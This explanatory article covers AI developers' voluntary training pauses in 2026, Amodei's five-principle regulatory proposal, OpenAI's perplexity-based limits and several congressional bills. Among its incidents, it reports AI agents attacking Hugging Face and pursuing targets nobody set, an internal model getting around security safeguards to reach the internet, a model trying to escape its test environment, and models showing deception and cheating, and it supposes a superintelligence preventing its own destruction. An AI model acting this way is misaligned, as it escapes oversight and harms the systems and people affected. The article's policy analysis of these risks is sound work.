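OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily halted or postponed some of its training twice in the second half of 2026. On 30 November, both companies published proposals for limits that would apply to their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than OpenAI and asked for a law that would let officials stop a training run.

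### Four pauses

The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

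Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems too, during tests the company had set up wrongly. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model attempts tasks and earns scores. Anthropic itself judged which environments were risky enough to stop.

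OpenAI's September pause was broader. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but don't explain how it ended. By then, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, OpenAI had rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as high on its scale for self-improvement. It could hardly have done that without evaluating the model, so at least some of the work had resumed.

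In the fourth pause, announced by Amodei on 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company first wanted better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also held back one frontier model from full internal use and suspended the general release of new ones.

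| Pause | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Pretraining, which the announced halt did not cover | The end of the two weeks, and 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Training in lower-risk environments | Anthropic's own judgement, after several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
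| Anthropic, November | Small-scale research, and security and safety work | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress by January |

No law required either company to prove that it had stopped. A president could have subpoenaed their records under the Defense Production Act, and the European Commission could have requested documents, but there is no sign that either did so to verify a pause.

Anthropic's delay is the easiest of the four to check. In October the company agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices from the inside. An evaluator with wide access would probably notice a pretraining run on tens of thousands of chips, though a few reinforcement-learning jobs would be easier to miss. But Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.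 METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, mostly with help from its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's summary of a TechCrunch article.

Anthropic mainly lost time to the delay. At the earlier price of $4.8 million a day, renting 100,000 chips for 42 days would come to about $200 million, but the company can use its chips in the meantime to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

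### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a rulebook the company first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

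A serious argument for such an exception is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most capable models may end up with the least careful companies. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed that developers put speed limits into their scaling policies, with an exception if keeping the promise would leave a company behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". To use that exception, a company would need evidence about its rival's safety practices. Anthropic's exception depends instead on the size of its lead. Amodei says that American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have a significant lead, and the exception could cover most of the situations where the pledge would matter.

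Nine months later the company delayed a training run anyway, though competition was as close as ever. It will evidently accept some delay without a binding promise. But a six-week delay is short enough to keep it in the race, whereas a pause under the old pledge could have lasted until the safeguards were ready. A company can easily promise such a pause while the danger is distant. As the condition for pausing gets closer to being met, competitors make the promise harder to keep, and the company can change it because the promise is its own.

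California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for that law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The attorney general therefore may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the scaling policy.

Both companies now say, in effect, that such promises are not enough. Altman and Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

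### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not pause

Amodei first made his case on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had given them. He thought more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage if they behaved the same way.

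He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense then, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to show the kinds of deception and cheating that researchers needed to study. Today's models show them, so he argues that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI later matched it. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. The antitrust protection in section 708 of the Defense Production Act could help with that legal problem.

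In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever lost that belief.

The first of these reasons applies only to a pause that China does not join, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and those who want a pause disagree about whether such a deal is achievable. If he would not, he needs to defend the claim that developers can build these systems safely, and Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes it.

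### Five principles for a law

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts, which Diario TI and Mynavi News describe in similar terms:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or licensed third party tests for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
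3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators access close to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
4. **A waiting period.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models.
5. **Safety conditions for further advance.** Officials block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

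The second and fifth parts would create a power to halt training. The first three would also give officials much of what an FDA reviewer has before ordering a clinical hold. In the Texas example, the company would have filed a risk assessment when it began training. An on-site evaluator could report the model's attempt to break out of its test environment, and a regulator could order the run to stop without the president having to find an old statute that applies.

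A bill would still have to define "unacceptable" risk, even though there is no agreed test for half-trained models. Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, but he gives no figures and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models.

Mowshowitz doubts that a company determined to game a risk assessment would find it very hard, and notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release. It matters more whether a bad result has consequences. It would if officials had the power to block a model and were willing to use it against a company with a great deal of money at stake.

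Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A developer that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. His proposal is much less friendly to the industry than the preemption Trump wants.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whose criticism Common Dreams (2026) reprints, says Anthropic's lobbyists have worked for something different. The only federal bill they have promoted, he says, was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock agrees with much of the new essay but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong bills. He suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Amodei has said that passing as much of it as possible will be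 one of his top priorities.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

The waiting period is the most novel of the five parts. It concerns recursive self-improvement, which Amodei treats as a spectrum, from developers using AI to write routine code, as Anthropic has for years, to a process in which each model builds its successor with no human involved. He says AI cannot yet carry out that fully automated process but may be able to soon, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

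If a developer finished training a much more capable model on 1 March, the proposed law would bar it from using that model to improve future ones until some date between 30 April and 30 May. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Researchers could use the time to study how the model behaves.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself, a 14-day wait for every model that advances the frontier. Under this rule, the new model could start on that work on 15 March. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen or drop it.

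The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calculated what 14 days might be worth. He assumed that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI, and that nothing at all advances during the waits:

6 × 14 = 84 days

That is under three months, and Häggström considers both assumptions generous. In practice research would continue during the wait, because the company could still use its previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The previous model is only slightly worse than the new one, so the developer loses little by using it during the wait.

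These numbers depend on a forecast that nobody can check yet, and a different account of how AI speeds up research would change them. Still, 126 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. He could best reply that the agency could lengthen the wait and that the fifth principle could stop progress at a threshold until safety caught up. The delay would then depend mostly on the thresholds, the part of his plan that has no numbers.

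Inspectors would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and the same change to a training program might do both. Claude already writes over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. An embedded evaluator could look through the records of what staff had asked the new model to do, but many cases would be borderline.

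### OpenAI's limit and its yardstick

Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the initial threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

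They favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure for these thresholds. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

1 ÷ √(1/2 × 1/8) = 4

The model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. A better model has a lower score.

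Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist, and he reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured mainly on a set of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model at around 0.76 began solving mathematics problems that had been open for years. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent between GPT-3.5 and that model:

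e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37 and e^(−0.76) ≈ 0.47

Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He suggests that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. One example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* explains.

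A limit on perplexity would capture gains that a cap on compute would miss, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous capabilities work best on a model that is closer to finished.

However, perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that in OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 differs little from GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from post-training, and a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. A developer that had reached the limit could use its chips for reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable, which is presumably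 why OpenAI also wants other evaluations.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Developers split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Measuring per character would remove much of that problem. The companies would also need the same test text, and it would have to stay secret, because a model that has trained on the text will predict it too well. OpenAI's own code can't easily serve as a common test for its competitors.

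The larger gap is that Altman and Brockman name nobody to enforce the limits, so for now a company that exceeded them would at most break a promise. They write that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the commitment and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they give government no specific role. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards companies promised under the voluntary White House accord. He called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

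### Who would gain from the rules

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Such accusations came in November, when Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complained that Amodei writes pages about how to align AI but nothing about how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. The partisan site Freedom Bunker carried his remarks in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

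Amodei answers the first complaint by saying that smaller companies would be exempt. The exemption helps a start-up selling video tools, but not one about to catch up with Anthropic. Such a company would suddenly need audits, embedded evaluators and very secure data centres. It would also be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so the paperwork alone would probably not keep it out. The security requirements might, if the incumbents helped set them at a level only they could reach.

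The waiting period, by contrast, would tend to disadvantage the leader. It applies to a model much more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would have to wait, while a challenger that was catching up might not. Capability thresholds would similarly hold back the leaders while others caught up. An incumbent that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for either rule.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. The government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June without publishing its evidence. An agency with power over training could also favour one company or punish another for its politics. Clinical hold procedures, which include written reasons and a right to ask for reconsideration, would reduce that danger but not remove it.

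Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think companies might capture the regulator. They argue that scientists cannot reliably tell what a model will be able to do later, so an agency that judges models one at a time will approve some dangerous ones. Companies would then carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, similarly objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright.

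Even if Westover and Sheffield are right about the tests, a regulator could refuse permission whenever it was unsure. The FDA can refuse when there is too little evidence, as well as when the evidence is bad. Amodei's wording would allow a regulator to do the same if the law put the burden of proof on the developer, as OpenAI's second principle does. Westover and Sheffield's objection would be very strong if officials had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it.

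### Rivals that keep going

A company that slows down alone cannot make its competitors follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and late November, according to Freedom Bunker. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He sides with those who want the laboratories to stop unilaterally and explain to the public why.

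For Amodei, competition is the reason to have a law, since one careless company could endanger everyone. He also wants companies to set common standards in the meantime because laws take time to pass, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported in September. An American law would settle the matter among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. If the 126-day estimate is roughly right and China did not slow down at all, a 60-day wait would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or more than two-thirds of a six-month one:

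126 ÷ 365 ≈ 35 percent and 126 ÷ 182 ≈ 69 percent

Amodei would protect the American lead by tightening export controls on chips, limiting China's remote access to data centres, and acting against companies that copy American models through distillation. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying, slower progress in America would slow them too. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, and large enough for the country to take reasonable precautions. A longer pause would use up the lead even on Mowshowitz's estimate, unless China agreed to pause too.

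## Bills in Congress that would pause, ban or shut down advanced AI

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes much further than its main rivals. Amodei wants regulators to judge frontier models one at a time, but this bill would stop all of the largest training runs at once and let them resume only after a new federal department had written rules for them.

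### A pause with no end date

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if they could not do it safely, and the 2023 pledge that Anthropic has since dropped. The sponsors complained that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up its words. This was a little unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some training in August, though only for weeks and on their own terms.

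Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the main terms of the House bill. The bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules.

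A clinical hold requires an official to examine a particular drug trial and order it to stop. This bill would stop the training by statute, with no order needed. A president who disliked the pause therefore could not prevent it by withholding an order, but could still decline to enforce it.

Smaller models would remain lawful. A developer could, for example, train a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

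6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations

Later training would presumably count toward the total, so this developer could use another 4 × 10^23 operations for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the pause applied to the model.

A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

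These penalties are far heavier than the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53. The threat of prison would also give engineers a strong reason to refuse orders to keep training.

### Fine-tuning an old model and training a new one

Suppose the pause begins on 1 March 2027. A company already sells a model with 500 billion parameters, which it trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations. It wants to fine-tune this model on 100 million tokens of medical notes so that it summarises patient records better. The job is tiny:

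6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 operations

At the working speed used earlier, 128 H100 chips could finish in about 100 minutes. The bill would still forbid it, because the threshold applies to the model's total compute, which the original run already took past 10^25. The company could keep selling the existing version, since the bill bars deployment only of unreleased systems.

Inspectors would have trouble catching a violation this small because a job on 128 chips, unlike a large pretraining run, is easy to hide for an afternoon. Enforcement would depend on records, whistleblowers and fear of prison.

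The restriction on modifying models could also hinder safety work. If users found a way to make the model give instructions for making a nerve agent, the company could not retrain it to refuse. It might put a separate filter in front of the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a prosecutor could argue that a new filter modifies the "system". Congress could exempt security fixes, but officials would then have to tell a fix from an upgrade, as they would under Amodei's waiting period.

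Suppose a second company has booked chips for a new pretraining run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations, due to start on 1 April. It could not start the run during the pause. After that, the department's permanent rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

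| | Fine-tuning the released model | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| During the pause | Unlawful, but the company may keep selling the existing version | Unlawful |
| After the pause | Lawful if it follows the department's rules | Lawful once the company has submitted a plan and met the rules |
| Releasing the result | Probably requires federal approval | Requires federal approval |

Much would depend on whether the department could reject a company's plan. If it could, the company would in effect need a licence to train. If it could only read the plan and comment, the company would have to report before training but would need a licence only for release. A developer that never intended to release its model could then train it and use it internally without a licence, as long as it followed the department's other rules.

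### What could delay the restart

Before the department could open, Congress would have to fund it, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to vote on the nominee. This can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013.

The new department would also have to write rules on which models are safe enough to train. Those would be much harder to write than the reporting rule under Biden's order, which the Commerce Department never finished. If the new department took one year to open and another to write its rules, the company with the 100-minute job would wait until March 2029.

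Lawsuits could prolong the pause. If a developer persuaded a judge to suspend the safety rules, the condition for ending the pause might no longer be met. The developer would do better to challenge the pause itself, perhaps on the free-speech grounds that other developers might use against a presidential stop order.

There is also no obvious test for "fully staffed", since most agencies always have some vacancies. A secretary who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. A president who wanted it over could hire 50 people, call that a full staff and approve very weak rules. Trump would probably do the latter, since he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". A deadline and minimum standards for the rules would limit both kinds of abuse.

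### The ban on superintelligence

The permanent ban would apply to any system that met either of two tests, one comparing its abilities with people's and the other about the danger it posed. The sponsors changed the wording in September. The later press release appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| Version | Comparison with people | Danger |
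|---|---|---|
| Summary, early September | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily do so after modification | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds human performance "across most domains" | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
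| House bill, as The Standard describes it | Surpasses human abilities in most fields | Can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

The change from "match" to "exceed" considerably narrows the ban. The early summary would have banned a model that does every kind of office work exactly as well as a competent professional. The later wording would allow that model unless it was dangerous enough to meet the second test. The early summary also covered models that someone could easily modify into a superintelligence, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by stopping one fine-tuning job short of superintelligence. The later press release does not mention such models.

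Even under the later wording, officials would have to decide which fields to count and whether a model must beat the average person or the best specialist. A model might surpass people in 51 fields out of 100 on one list and in 45 out of 100 on another, and only the first result would make it illegal. The danger test is no easier to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity.

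This is arguably too vague for a law that sends people to prison, and courts can strike down criminal laws that do not make clear what they forbid. The recklessness requirement would protect an engineer who did not know that a model might cross the legal threshold. It would also make convictions harder to win, because developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

The sponsors partly avoid this problem by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which officials can test for before a superintelligence exists. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

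Congress used a similar method in the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, which named particular models and listed features so that police and manufacturers would know what counted as an "assault weapon". Manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without the listed features. A developer could likewise train its model using just under 10^25 operations.

The precursor list is much less exact than a list of rifle parts. A model that bluffs at poker deceives humans, and Amodei says today's models already show some of the more worrying kinds of deception. Read literally, the list might forbid most of the leading models now on sale. If the sponsors mean only serious deception, the department would have to specify what counts as serious and how to measure it.

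The vagueness objection is therefore strong against the permanent ban but weak against the pause, which depends mainly on a number that developers can calculate before they start. The bill would also have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That would be a poor last resort, because a system that could disempower humanity might also be able to prevent its own destruction. In practice, the bill would have to rely mainly on the compute threshold and the precursor list.

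### What people would lose by waiting

The bill would delay useful models along with dangerous ones. Trump says he will not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about its potential for medical breakthroughs. Much useful scientific software would fall outside the pause. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and won its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024, took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. Hospitals could also keep using any large model already on the market.

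They would have to do without the next generation of models, and some patients might die whom a better model would have helped save. The sponsors think the risk of building it is larger. Several employees of AI companies agree and have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

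A simple calculation shows how much depends on such beliefs. Suppose better AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century, and a catastrophe would wipe out all of it. A two-year pause costs two years of benefits. It is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than:

2 ÷ 100 = 2 percentage points

The figure would be lower if the calculation included the lives that a catastrophe would end, and higher for a longer pause. Someone with Scholz's view would expect a well-used pause to reduce the risk by far more than two percentage points. But anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would reject the pause, since even eliminating the risk would lower it by only a tenth of a point. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk or of how much a pause would reduce it.

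The case for forbidding changes to released models is weaker. The 100-minute medical job would probably add very little danger, and patients would lose some benefit if it were stopped. Congress could let companies fine-tune existing models up to a compute limit, which would have to be low enough to exclude large reinforcement-learning runs.

### Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause

Another objection is that developers would keep buying chips and thinking of better training methods during a pause, then use everything at once when it ended. Suppose the number of chips available for a run doubles every year, and better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result. A developer could then make the equivalent of a fourfold larger run after one year and a sixteenfold larger one after two:

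2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 4 = 16

Without a pause, the public would probably see the fourfold model first, and researchers would have a year to find its flaws. After a two-year pause, the first new model might be the full sixteenfold jump.

The developer would be no further ahead on that day than if the pause had never happened. It would probably be behind, because investors would have less reason to pay for chips that companies could not use for large training runs. So the pause would still give people more time. But they would lose experience with the models in between, which matters if safety researchers learn mostly by studying the newest systems. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

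The bill would leave plenty of room for ideas to accumulate. On 100,000 chips, a run of 9.6 × 10^24 operations takes just under three days:

(9.6 × 10^24) ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 240,000 seconds

A company could run about 130 of these experiments a year without reaching the threshold. It might also keep using its best existing models to suggest improvements. The bill's restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence might prevent some of this, depending on how strictly the department applied it.

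Officials could handle much of the problem by restarting training slowly. The department might at first approve runs only a little larger than those before the pause, then allow larger ones as test results for each new model came in. The bill's provision for safety rules seems broad enough to allow this, but a secretary who wanted to end the pause quickly might not do it. Congress could write the gradual restart into the bill, which would give developers less to gain from stockpiling chips.

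Sanders does not think a slowdown is enough as a first step. "When you are racing towards a cliff," he said at the bill's introduction, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one. The bill would direct the new department to help seek such an agreement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

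The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in July after the Hugging Face break-in, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported as "unprecedented" in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

A shutdown power would suit an emergency like that one. The government could order a company to turn off agents that were attacking another company's computers, including unreleased ones. The government would not need to wait for a new department or halt every other developer.

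The power would apply less clearly to training. An order to shut down a model would also interrupt any reinforcement learning, which requires a running model. During pretraining, the company could argue that there is not yet a working model to shut down. Defining "model" to include one still in training would remove most of the doubt. In the Texas example, the model had already tried to escape its test environment, so officials would have a specific incident to act on.

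The main weakness of a kill switch is that officials must learn about the danger in time. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach, according to Sanders' office, and an official outside the company would usually find out even later. A kill switch would work better alongside embedded evaluators or a short deadline for reporting incidents.

### The data centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), U.S. Senate bill S. 4214, would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Its conditions include stable electricity bills, protection of the environment, union labour, and no taxpayer subsidies, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). Local people would also have the power to approve or reject each project.

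This would limit the size of training runs, because companies would run out of places to put more chips. Companies would also accumulate chips more slowly during a pause. But it would not restrict runs in existing data centres. A company using 100,000 chips could repeat the 13-day run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations 28 times a year. It could also replace old chips with faster ones, unless officials treated that as a forbidden upgrade.

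Most of the conditions concern neighbours and workers more than the danger of the models. A company could meet all of them by using union labour and solar power for its data centre, and still train a model that tried to escape. The moratorium on construction could also last much longer than its supporters intend, because ending it would require a second law, which the House and Senate might not agree on.

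### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy a covered model unless they complied with the programme, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day they did so anyway, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum fine for a full year would be:

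($1 million × 365) ÷ $20 billion ≈ 1.8 percent

The tests would include classified evaluations and attacks at least as strong as those that real users attempt. The department would also develop ways to contain dangerous systems. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, officials would consider the "potential nationalization" of superintelligence development if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill, which comes from a Republican and a Democrat, only asks for options on this. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for a permanent system.

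The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not cover training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls it "a great first step" but points out in its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, that developers would not have to disclose a model before training it or using it internally. The government might therefore learn about a dangerous model only when its developer wanted to release it.

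This criticism also applies partly to the Great American AI Act draft, which relies on audits and incident reports. But its fines of up to $1 million a day are larger than the penalties in the state laws it would displace for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The last of the narrower bills, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5061, dates from 21 July. It cites laws on public records, advisory committees, critical infrastructure, classified information and the intelligence agencies, which suggests that it is more about protecting AI development from spies and saboteurs than about stopping a training run.

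| Bill | Training | Release | Operation | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, from 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes, for banned systems | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Possibly, by shutting down the model | Possibly, by restricting it | Yes | No |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Only by limiting new capacity | No | No | Yes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No | No |

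An official facing the Texas emergency would probably find the Kill Switch Act the most useful of these bills. The Sanders and Casar bill would do more to prevent the emergency, because under it the company could not have started the run.

### After the November election

None of these bills appears to have left committee. The Senate version of the Sanders and Casar bill is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. All of them will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

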